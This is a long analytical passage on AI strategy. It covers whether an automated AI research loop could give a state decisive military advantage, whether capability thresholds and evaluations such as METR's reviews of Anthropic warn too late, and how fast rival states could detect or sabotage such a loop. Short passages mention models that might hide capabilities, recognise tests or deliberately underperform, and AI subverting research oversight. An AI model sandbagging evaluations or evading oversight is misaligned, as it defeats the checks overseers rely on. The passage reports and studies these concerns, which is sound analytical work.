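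Much of this argument depends on how far costs would fall. Pimpale gives an example in which a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, which gives the missile's owner the advantage. The defender would have the advantage if interceptors cost $100,000. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and Pimpale forecasts only about a tenfold one, which would make the two costs equal. Cheap decoys could then give the missile's owner the advantage again.

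Even a tenfold reduction in costs looks optimistic on Pimpale's own evidence, which comes from the accounts of two rocket companies. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales, and the remaining 31 to 51 per cent on production and operations. Even if AI reduced all the other spending to zero, production and operations would have to become three to five times cheaper to reach a tenfold reduction. Some of that saving is plausible. For example, a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out its orientation, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

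A leader might also accept a strike that left some of the enemy's weapons intact. American policy has long treated losing two cities as much better than losing 20, although many academics think destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal makes little difference because the remaining 10 per cent would still be devastating. Winter-Levy regards how much damage a country would accept as a political question rather than a technical one. Pimpale adds that more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might cut the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders less reluctant to order one.

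The sceptics concede most on speed. Their case assumes that defenders have time to respond, and Winter-Levy accepts that dangerous "windows" could open if AI improved faster than states adapted. A rival would see new satellites or missile defences, but it might not notice that AI had become much better at analysing the intelligence its enemy already collected. Lalwani says a very fast takeoff "could really change the calculus", and the proponents fear that a recursion would cause such a takeoff.

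AI would not remove every obstacle to military dominance within six months. Better analysis could reveal many mobile launchers in that time, and cyberattacks might disrupt command systems. But tracking every submarine and stopping the surviving missiles would probably require hardware that takes years to build. Leaders would also have to trust an untested plan with their own cities at stake. A lead of a few months therefore seems unlikely to produce a strategic monopoly, though a lead of several years seems more likely to.

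A state that did gain a decisive advantage might not use it. Delaney distinguishes being almost certain to win from being able to win while losing almost nothing, and the United States might decide that subduing China was not worth the resources or the lost trade. The United States had better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and the Taliban, but did not defeat them.

### Planning without knowing the answer

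A RAND strategy paper published in September 2026 leaves open whether a lead in AI becomes military dominance. According to the summary in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), the best American strategy depends on five uncertainties, including whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible. Acting alone may make sense if such an advantage is possible and the United States can expect to keep it. If it is impossible, for example because the technology spreads too easily, no country can use AI to dictate terms to the world.

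RAND recommends a "Freedom of Action" strategy of spending money now to keep several options available. The United States would monitor frontier AI and computing power more closely at home and abroad, develop technology for checking compliance with possible agreements, prepare its security institutions for AI, and draw up emergency plans. Much of this would be useful whether or not a lead in AI becomes military dominance. The monitoring, for example, could support a bid for dominance, an agreement with China, or an effort to stop a rival's project.

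If the United States keeps every option open, China may not be able to tell whether it is preserving the option of dominance or pursuing dominance. A purely American analysis can miss this drawback. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, also gives reasons to doubt how attractive the option is. According to the commentary, the winner of the race will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives AI. If AI undermines deterrence, states will take great risks to preserve their ability to retaliate, and the danger will be grave whoever wins.

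### When fear of dominance is enough

The proponents could accept much of the sceptics' case and still argue that rivals would act. Mueller thinks stability depends less on what AI can do than on what leaders believe it can do. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly attributes the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first mover would gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone had superintelligence.

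This is a good explanation of why a state might attack, but it doesn't show that attacking would be wise. A model in Patell and Guest's appendix helps to separate the two. A state that fears its rival's AI can fight a preventive war at cost c, or wait and risk losing its sovereignty, which would cost V. If p is the chance that its rival will use a decisive advantage against it, waiting is better as long as

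p ≤ c/V

Suppose losing sovereignty would be ten times as bad as the war, so the threshold for attacking is 10 per cent. In the model, the rival is certain to gain a decisive advantage, but the state can multiply p, the chance that the rival would use the advantage, by the chance that such an advantage is possible. If the state puts p at 40 per cent and the chance that the advantage is possible at 50 per cent, it estimates the risk at 20 per cent and attacks. If the true chance that the advantage is possible is only 20 per cent, the real risk is 8 per cent and the attack is a mistake. The sceptics' technical arguments therefore matter even if leaders' beliefs determine what happens, because they help to show whether those beliefs are reasonable.

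Mistaken fears also call for different remedies. Patell and Guest suggest ways the United States could show that it wouldn't threaten other states' survival. It could train its AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, or keep many of its chips in a country that could seize them if the United States broke its promise. More speculatively, it could build weapons that work only in response to an attack. Such promises are hard to believe, since a state with overwhelming power might not be deterred by the penalty for breaking them, and an aggressive government might replace a restrained one. But they don't have to be fully convincing if rivals already doubt that dominance is possible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr (2026) also prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war.

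A worried state can also strengthen its own nuclear deterrent by dispersing launchers, building decoys and isolating command systems from outside networks. This can be dangerous, Winter-Levy warns, because launchers that drive faster have more accidents and giving junior commanders authority to launch makes unintended nuclear war more likely. But a stronger deterrent would protect the state against a strategic monopoly without requiring it to attack a rival whose lead might never produce one.

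## Whether model capability thresholds warn too late

A state that fears a rival's lead needs early warning, whether it plans to disperse its missile launchers or sabotage the rival's datacentres. It could look for that warning in what individual models can do. A capability threshold combines a test, an alarming score, and a decision that follows if a model reaches that score. For example, a company might give each new model 100 research problems and promise that no model solving more than 80 will work without supervision.

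Judging whether a model can do AI research takes a mixture of evidence. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. One required the model to do open-ended research and write a report, and another was a restricted version of a popular contest to train a small language model quickly.

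The argument for ranking recursion highest assumes that tests like these reveal the danger too late. The events of 2026 support this assumption more strongly for some thresholds than for others.

### Anthropic's threshold and the July models

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, contains a threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways the company can reach it. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. Anthropic must observe or expect this doubling, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

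Replacing the staff is a capability threshold in the ordinary sense because it concerns what one model can do. The doubling concerns the whole research programme, although much of the evidence for it comes from successive models' scores.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the company's models up to 15 July. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but the company also considered it plausible that the overall speedup had exceeded two.

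METR read the private version and published its review on 5 November. It calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

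The July models were therefore a close call, and nobody has shown that Anthropic missed a clear crossing. But the public learned how close it was only 113 days after the period the report covers. In that time, a company makes more than seven months of progress at twice the earlier pace, and about three years of progress at ten times that pace.

On 6 November, Cotra went further than METR's review and concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR had also published its estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup the day before. Cotra's conclusion is compatible with the review because the review covered models from July, while Cotra was describing the company in the autumn.

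Four days later, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Outsiders can't properly check the decision, because Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment and hasn't disclosed how much acceleration it expects, or when.

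Some of the best evidence of a lag comes from successive versions of an Anthropic investor document. On 26 October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred. If a company with all its own records can notice an acceleration late, a foreign intelligence service will probably notice it even later.

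This evidence is a problem for tracking the pace of research as well as for testing single models. Proponents want states to watch for changes like a doubling in that pace, but Anthropic's evidence of the doubling also came late, because a benchmark score reflects research that has already taken place. The threshold for replacing the staff gave even less warning. In November, Anthropic did not think Mythos 5.2 was close to meeting it, even though the company's pace of research had roughly doubled.

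### Why scores arrive late

A developer can use a model internally before outsiders know it exists. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August report disclosed an internal system, Model 2, that the company had no plans to release. A government that tested only public models would never have tested it. METR received scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models.

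Leaving out internal models affects estimates of the pace of progress as well as of the best current ability. Mowshowitz reports that an earlier Anthropic document put the acceleration at about 1.7, and that adding recent internal models raised this to about 1.9. A foreign analyst would not know these models' scores or when employees began using them.

Even with complete data, a change of pace takes time to detect. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year. If a developer's pace doubles, its best model will be only 3.5 points above the old trend after three months, and one unusually good model could produce the same gap. In the spring of 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* noted that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect a large, one-time increase in training compute. METR did not rule out that explanation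 until November.

Tests also run out of difficult questions. METR often measures a model by how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks, because only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. Five tasks can't distinguish well between strong models. If a model with a true success rate of 50 per cent tried each task once, it would pass at least four of the five about 19 per cent of the time. Longer tasks would help, but somebody has to write them and find skilled people to attempt them for comparison.

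Anthropic had a similar problem in its February risk report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's models had already reached the ceiling on most of the company's autonomy tests. The risk report also relied on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought this evidence inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because nobody had publicly reported Claude Opus 4.6 automating any key field of research since its release. That reason is sensible, but it is available only after a model has been in use for some time.

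Some models may also do worse on a test than they could. In the August report, Anthropic lists two relevant limitations of its misalignment assessment: models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, and they might more often recognise that they are being tested. If a model deliberately held back, a threshold would look further away than it was.

A test score also doesn't reflect the size of the workforce. Two companies with the same model get the same score, even if one runs 1,000 copies as researchers and the other runs a million. If research speed rises with the cube root of the workforce, as the proponents' tenfold illustration implies, the second company does research ten times as fast. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, guesses that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as outside users. Testers with an ordinary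 budget can't observe what a model achieves at that scale.

The lag is longest for thresholds set far above human ability. If a recursion produces a model that plainly outperforms the best scientists, a test of that model may be accurate, but the recursion will already have been running for some time. This is a good reason not to wait for obvious superintelligence, but a much weaker reason to ignore the model that makes a recursion possible, because that model may come from a laboratory where people still do necessary work.

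### Why tests can also lead

The most serious objection to the claim that capability thresholds warn too late is that AI must be able to do research before it can take the research over. Evaluators can test for that ability, and the right test could warn of a recursion before it begins. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) classifies capability tests as leading indicators for this reason. The objection is so serious because it concerns the same danger that the claim's proponents want states to deter.

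A government can get more warning by setting the threshold lower. Suppose it sets the threshold 14 points on the Epoch index below the level at which a model could do all AI research. At the ordinary pace of progress, it gets a year's notice. At twice that pace it gets six months, and at ten times that pace only about five weeks. But the recursion has not started when a model crosses this threshold, so the amount of notice depends on the pace of partly automated research. A threshold set well below the level of full automation could therefore give several months' notice even if the recursion that followed was extremely fast.

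Nobody knows which score corresponds to full automation. Chan and colleagues point out that benchmarks mostly test software engineering, rather than coming up with research ideas or deciding which to pursue. It is also unclear how much a high-scoring model would raise productivity in a real laboratory. A low threshold might therefore cause a false alarm years before AI could choose good research goals. A false alarm does little harm if the response is another round of tests, but much more if the response is sabotage.

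Developers can also test a model before it is in use. The August report includes a section on Anthropic's review of models before internal deployment, and the company's new 14-day wait leaves time for tests before a frontier model is used in research on its successors. Pretraining loss is available even earlier, before reinforcement learning, and Kaplan considers it useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pachocki proposes that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they are good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A low enough limit could pause a model's development before the model was able to do research.

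A model that can break into a rival's military networks is dangerous even if its developer never uses it to build another model. A state that watched only for automated research would miss this threat, and a direct test of the model's hacking ability would be the better indicator. The same applies to a system that tracks submarines, although no government would let a rival test one.

Evaluators can also compare models from different countries on the same tasks, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. No such comparison exists for research processes. METR needed an invitation and a large amount of confidential data to assess even one American company. A Chinese agency could test a public Claude model itself but could not expect access to Anthropic's records.

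This advantage shrinks as companies keep more of their best models to themselves. Two governments could agree on how good each other's public models are while both badly underestimate what the laboratories are using.

### The export-control action of June 2026

The United States has already acted forcefully over particular models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

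An executive order the same month called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the Lawfare analysis argues that the framework is a licensing system in practice.

The episode shows that a government can act on a model without first deciding whether its developer has automated research. A model has a name, an owner and a release date, which makes it easy to target with a legal order. Research automation spreads gradually through a company, and officials would first have to define what they wanted to stop.

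But the Commerce Department was dealing with an American company, which it has legal authority over and can expect to comply. It has no such authority over Moonshot AI or DeepSeek. The episode therefore provides little evidence that a capability threshold would work as a red line between rival states, where the deterring state has to rely on threats.

It also concerned access to models, not their use in research. A company can withdraw a model from customers and keep using it to build the next one, unless the government forbids that too. Even 30 days' notice before release could come long after internal use begins. With 30 days' notice of Fable 5, for example, officials would have first seen a model as capable as Mythos Preview about two and a half months after Anthropic's employees began using it.

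### Training compute as a warning sign

Governments can also set a threshold on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate this number before training begins, and the government doesn't have to agree with the developer about how to test the finished model. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses 10^26 operations in its definition of a frontier model.

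Training compute has become a less informative measure. Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan thinks better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth in capability in recent years.

A fixed limit on training compute becomes looser whenever software improves. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take about a third of that in a year and a ninth in two years. In a recursion that worked ten times as fast, efficiency would triple ten times in one year and reduce the requirement by a factor of about 59,000, if software could improve that far. The limit would therefore lose its value as a warning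 fastest during such a recursion, when a rival would most need it.

Lowering the limit each year would help, but the government would need to know how fast efficiency was improving inside the leading companies. Kaplan's disclosure suggests outsiders have been getting even the current numbers wrong.

The total stock of chips remains a much better indicator than the size of one training run. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a country without enough chips can't run a million AI researchers, however efficient its last training run was. But a state can have the chips and datacentres for a recursion without having begun one.

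### Measuring the research process directly

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures of how far AI research has been automated and its effects. Some are capability tests and staff surveys, but most of the others concern how a company runs day to day. The table covers six of these, with a judgement of what each could reveal.

| Measure | What a change could reveal | Where the data could come from |
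|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Staff are moving from doing experiments to checking AI's work, or have stopped checking it | Company records |
| What AI systems have permission to do | A company has removed a step that needed human approval | Company records |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | AI is choosing research directions or approving large experiments | Company records, confidential reports to governments |
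| How a company divides its computing power | Chips are moving from customers to AI researchers and their experiments | Confidential reports, public estimates |
| Capital's share of research spending | Spending is moving from salaries to machines | Confidential reports |
| Number of researchers | Research is growing without more hiring | Company records, public estimates |

Several measures of automated AI research could change before any new model has a test score. If a company let AI systems approve their own experiments in March, its list of permissions would show the change that month, but a model from those experiments might not reach an outside evaluator until the summer. Measures of chip use and staff time also reflect the size of the AI workforce, which a test of one model does not measure.

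Each measure is ambiguous on its own. A falling number of researchers could mean that AI has replaced them or that the company is short of money. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using the measures together. For example, an increase in high-stakes decisions made by AI would be especially worrying if people were also finding more defects in its research.

They also want companies to track what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much human oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Relevant measures include the number of incidents in which AI subverts the research process and a retrospective check on how well oversight worked. Tracking the gap bears on the proponents' fear of losing control, because a test can show that a model is an excellent researcher but not whether anyone still understands the research.

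A process threshold needs a precise definition too. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) says the leading company has fully automated its research if it could fire its entire technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25 per cent. Cotra admits that the 25 per cent figure is arbitrary. AI reaches an earlier milestone, "adequacy", when it could make any progress without people, however slowly.

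A project that had just passed the adequacy milestone might run without people but at a hundredth of the normal human pace, too slowly to pose much danger of getting ahead of anyone. A partly automated project could be far faster. A useful trigger would therefore have to consider both how little a project depends on people and how fast it is moving.

No company will fire its researchers to test whether it has crossed the threshold. It could get a rougher answer by having AI run one project alone for a month and comparing the results with those of a team of humans and AI. But the company would have to agree to the experiment and report the results honestly, and it has little reason to do so if it is racing for dominance.

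Access is the main obstacle to measuring the process. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations could begin by using public sources to estimate researcher numbers and the division of computing power. For more sensitive data, they propose confidential reports to governments, possibly combined into totals for the whole industry. Such totals would protect trade secrets but could hide one company that was far ahead of the others.

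Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators, who would also monitor its process measures and report incidents. Their monitoring could give the American public and government much earlier warning than tests of released models. It would help China only if the evaluators published enough detail and Chinese officials believed them.

### Which indicator gives the earliest warning

The best indicator depends on how far automation has gone and on what the observer can see.

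| Situation | Indicator likely to lead | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No model can yet do all AI research | Tests of research ability, with a threshold well below full automation | Nobody knows the right score |
| A model can do the research but has not started | Tests before internal use, and changes in what AI may do without approval | Both require access to the company |
| AI already does most or all of the research | Measures of the AI workforce, human involvement and research pace | Companies can hide or misreport them |
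| A model could harm a rival without a recursion | Tests of the specific capability, such as hacking | The most dangerous model may be secret |
| The observer has no access to models or laboratories | Total chips, datacentres and electricity | They show the means, not the use |

The claim that thresholds warn too late is therefore strongest once automated research is under way, or when the threshold is set at a plainly superhuman level. It is weakest before automated research begins, because testing models for research ability could then give more notice than waiting for full automation. A state that ranks recursion first, as the proponents do, still has good reason to test whether models can start it.

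Access matters at least as much as the choice of indicator. The American government can demand to test a company's models before the company uses them internally, and could require reports on how the company uses its chips and how its researchers spend their time. Without spies or an inspection agreement, the Chinese government can test only the company's public models and count its datacentres, so it will probably have to use the least informative indicators to judge whether a recursion has begun.

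## Whether states could respond before the loop finishes

Suppose Chinese officials suspect, from datacentre counts and tests of public models, that an American company has begun a recursion. Their response time runs from the day the recursion begins to the day they disrupt it, which includes the time they take to detect it, confirm it, agree on a response and carry it out. If the recursion is likely to finish before then, the threat of sabotage gives the company little reason to hold back.

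### How long states have taken in the past

No state has tried to stop a recursion, so the closest evidence comes from weapons programmes. The durations in the table are approximate. They are least certain for Stuxnet, a computer worm usually attributed to the United States and Israel, because neither government has published a history of it.

| Case | Detection | Assessment and decision | Action |
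|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962 | About a month, from the first deliveries in September to an American spy plane's photographs on 14 October | Eight days, until President Kennedy announced a blockade on 22 October | Two days to start the blockade, and four more until Moscow agreed to withdraw the missiles |
| Syria's secret reactor, 2001–2007 | About six years, until Israel obtained photographs from inside the building in March 2007 | About six months | One night of bombing in September 2007 |
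| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, 2002–2010 | A year or two of construction, until an opposition group exposed the site in August 2002 | About four years, until work on Stuxnet began in earnest | Three or four years, until roughly 1,000 centrifuges had failed |

Cuba was the fastest case, partly because the Pentagon had told the navy three weeks before Kennedy's announcement to prepare for a blockade. But on 19 September, when the first missiles were already on the island, American intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet Union would probably not put missiles there. In Syria, the bombing took one night, but Israel needed years to find out what the building was. Stuxnet was slow at every stage, and Abecassis writes in MIRI's essay that it probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In all three cases a state eventually acted, so the table leaves out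 any programme that nobody noticed in time.

An automated AI research loop would probably be harder to detect than a reactor or a missile site, because a company could start one in datacentres it already runs. Assessing it would also be slow. METR needed eleven weeks to estimate how much Anthropic had sped up, even with the company's records and cooperation.

The facts can also change while analysts are still working. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI completed 1 per cent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 per cent in August. An intelligence report on the company that took those five months to write would have been badly out of date when it was finished.

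Leaders would then have to agree that automated research is a threat. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government on a sudden advance towards AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Delaney notes that a larger share of influential people in China doubt that the current approach to AI will lead to superintelligence, which could further delay a decision there.

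Hendrycks and Khoja expect less delay, because intelligence agencies and military cyber units already have a mandate to spy on rivals' technology and prepare disruptions. That is a good reason to expect states to prepare, but political leaders would have to decide whether to attack another nuclear power's leading companies, and that may well take them longer than eight days.

Suppose detection takes two months, assessment six weeks, the decision two weeks and the action one month. The response then takes five months, longer than in Cuba but much shorter than in Syria or Iran.

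### How long a recursion would last

Hendrycks and Khoja report that Abecassis thinks a recursion could take days to weeks, and they reply that most projections give months to years. But Abecassis doesn't give a figure in days or weeks in MIRI's essay. He writes only that some people find it plausible that a recursion could go "too quickly" for a rival to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja don't name the projections they mean. In the earlier post that Abecassis quotes, Hendrycks wrote that a recursion would probably take months, without giving a calculation.

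The shortest durations given for the loop probably come from Bostrom's "fast takeoff" of minutes, hours or days. Bostrom used the term for one category in a classification, not as a forecast based on how developers train models. Jason Ross Arnold, the political scientist who wrote AI Frontiers' essay on observability, also cites fast takeoff when he doubts that spies and inspectors could keep up.

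The longer estimates rest on more explicit reasoning. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, calculate that the pace of AI progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They assume that the return to research, r, stays between 1.2 and 1.9 and that no other bottleneck appears.

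That result is sensitive to its inputs. If software efficiency initially doubles every six months and extra researchers are fully productive, the pace takes about 19 months to rise tenfold when r is 1.9, and more than four years when r is 1.2. The calculation also stops at a tenfold pace, which is where the illustration in *Superintelligence Strategy* begins. If replacing people with AI multiplied the pace immediately, superintelligence could arrive much sooner.

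Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues gave a more specific timeline in their scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. In it, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent about nine months later.

Surveys of experts give longer periods. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts estimated how soon AI would greatly surpass everyone in most professions once it reached human level. The median answer was a 10 per cent chance within two years and a 75 per cent chance within 30. Opinion may have shifted since. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which more than half the participants gave at least even odds to a tenfold acceleration of technology within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Both questions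 start from AI that can do most jobs, but a recursion could begin with AI that is good only at AI research.

The best reason to doubt a recursion of days or weeks is that training takes time. Chan and colleagues note that the longest training runs now last three months or more. A recursion that finished in two weeks would have to avoid training a large new model from scratch, for example by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training. Nobody knows how much improvement that can produce. Months to years is therefore the better-supported range, but a shorter recursion remains possible.

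Dates extrapolated from accelerating curves deserve particular caution. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) describes how, in 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population and found that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and population growth had been slowing for decades by then.

Even a recursion that lasts for years may give little useful notice. Ord describes a simple 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers take over the improvement of computer chips. The first doubling of speed takes two years, and each later one takes half as long as the last, so speed becomes infinite after four years. A state that needs five months to respond would have to recognise the danger by month 43, when it would have seen only three doublings and nearly all the growth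 would still be to come.

### The timing window

For deterrence to work as the proponents intend, a recursion has to last longer than the rival takes to respond. It also can't last much longer than the leader's calendar lead, because the rival would then automate its own research before the leader had finished. The range of suitable durations is therefore roughly the lead minus the response time. If the rival needs five months to respond, that range is one month wide for a six-month lead and seven months wide for a twelve-month lead.

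| Calendar lead | Window if the response takes 2 months | Window if it takes 5 months | Window if it takes 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months | none | none |
| 6 months | 4 months | 1 month | none |
| 9 months | 7 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| 12 months | 10 months | 7 months | 4 months |

Most estimates of the American lead over China in 2026 fell between four and nine months. If a response takes five months, the window (the lead minus the response time) is at most four months. If a recursion were equally likely to last any time up to two years, its duration would fall inside a one-month window about 4 per cent of the time and a seven-month window 29 per cent of the time. With a six-month lead, cutting the response time from five months to two would raise the chance from 4 to 17 per cent.

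These narrow windows are the main problem with the claim that a recursion would be too fast for rivals to match but slow enough for them to stop. Delaney acknowledges the trade-off, but expects that a takeoff of months to years would give China enough time. That range is much wider than the window. A three-month recursion would finish before a five-month response, and a three-year recursion would give China time to start its own.

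A state may be unable to match a rival's project in time but still able to interrupt it, because interrupting a project is usually easier than matching it. For example, a state that needs six months to automate its own research might need only three to disrupt the leader's. The argument holds only if catching up takes comfortably longer than disruption, and the current gap between the United States and China is barely large enough for that.

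The upper limit of the window is less strict than the lower one. In the earlier example of two projects six months apart, the leader is 60 months of ordinary progress ahead on the day its rival automates. If the leader can use that gap to cripple the rival's project, it may still achieve dominance even if its recursion takes a year or more. A recursion that escapes human control is dangerous however long it takes, so the upper limit doesn't apply to the proponents' second reason for deterrence.

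A rival may have less time to respond than the lower limit suggests, because the leading state's AI could make that state's networks much harder to attack well before the AI became superintelligent. The rival would then have to act before those defences were ready, which might be only a few weeks into the recursion.

A country further behind than China has a wider window. If Russia were three years behind the United States, a five-month response would leave a window of 31 months. Russia also has little hope of competing by other means, which is one reason Delaney gives that it might be more willing than China to attack.

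The time available to respond can also shrink while states are complying with an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading country that pauses AI development while a follower might secretly continue. The leader is safe only if it can detect cheating and restart before the follower catches up. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. A leader that needed eight months to respond would be safe for the first year but not by the end of the second.

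### Preparing the response in advance

States could respond faster by making most decisions before a recursion begins. They could announce the threat, agree on an escalation ladder and prepare the means of disruption, so that leaders would only have to approve an existing plan. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that, for AI policy in general, governments should prepare measures now and activate them as evidence appears, because progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. They suggest that countries run war games and clarify whether and how they would deter others from expanding automated research.

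Preparation would mostly shorten the time needed to decide and act. If it cut that time from six weeks to ten days in the five-month example, the total would still be almost four months, because detection and assessment would take as long as before. A government could save a few more days by letting certain warning signs trigger an attack automatically, but it would lose its last chance to notice a false alarm.

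Prepared measures may also stop working when the target company changes its systems, and a rival that discovers them may take them for the start of an attack.

It is also unclear how much delay the action would cause. Abecassis points out that developers monitor training closely and can return to the last sound version of a model after an attack. In the strategy exercises he has taken part in, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but never stopped it.

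Delaney counts Chinese action as effective if it delays American AI by at least six months, about enough to cancel a six-month lead. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power unless it acted. If it did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would achieve such a delay, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Together, these estimates give the whole sequence about a 25 per cent chance. They are one analyst's judgements, but they are more precise than anything the proponents have published about their proposal.

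### Moving the trigger earlier

A state that can't respond quickly enough can start responding sooner, which helps more than any other change. Suppose it acts on a sign that appears four months before a recursion begins. If its response takes five months, it will be in time as long as the recursion lasts more than one month. The window for a six-month lead grows from one month to five.

Abecassis would rather draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacentres, which are easier to monitor. He thinks that waiting for a company to deploy AI that can carry out a recursion is about as late as a state could react. Hendrycks and Khoja are also open to earlier lines.

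But an earlier line covers more activity that is harmless. The chips that could run the loop also serve ordinary customers, and Abecassis concedes that his approach would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. Delaney warns that a country could keep adding small amounts of computing power without giving its rivals a clear moment to intervene. Automated research has the same problem, and it is harder to measure than the number of chips.

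Abecassis also thinks the plan for inspections is circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states use the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspectors. But without inspectors, a state may not know when its rival has crossed the line, so the threat is hard to believe. He thinks states might have to threaten something other than AI projects to get inspections started, and doubts that anyone has tried this before.

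An earlier threshold for action also changes what states are deterring. If they act on the size of datacentres because they could not respond to recursion in time, recursion is still the reason for the policy, but datacentre size becomes the first trigger.

### Leaving the line unclear

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining how destructive, and nobody has brought down the American power grid. Delaney gives a similar example. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be more aggressive if it knew it faced no risk.

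Uncertainty of this kind could make a company or government more cautious about moving towards full automation, but it doesn't speed up the response, and speed matters more for sabotage than for retaliation. The United States could retaliate for an attack on its power grid days or weeks later. Under MAIM, a state has to respond before the recursion finishes, because it can't punish anyone once it has lost its ability to resist. A leader confident of finishing in two months would have little reason to worry about exactly where a slower rival had drawn its line.

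An unclear line could also cause a conflict that neither side wants. If an American company thinks it has not crossed the line but Chinese officials think it has, the first clear warning may be an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect continuing talks to reduce this danger, and suggest that small early escalations could show where the line is. This also takes time. If the other side needed three weeks to notice, interpret and reply to each escalation, four escalations would take almost three months.

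Contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether speed is the larger problem. Sarah Kreps argues that the long, ambiguous period before AGI is more likely to cause miscalculation, and that faster development could make relations more stable by shortening that period. If she is right, slowing AI development would give states more time to respond but would also prolong the period in which they could misjudge each other.

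### Better and faster intelligence

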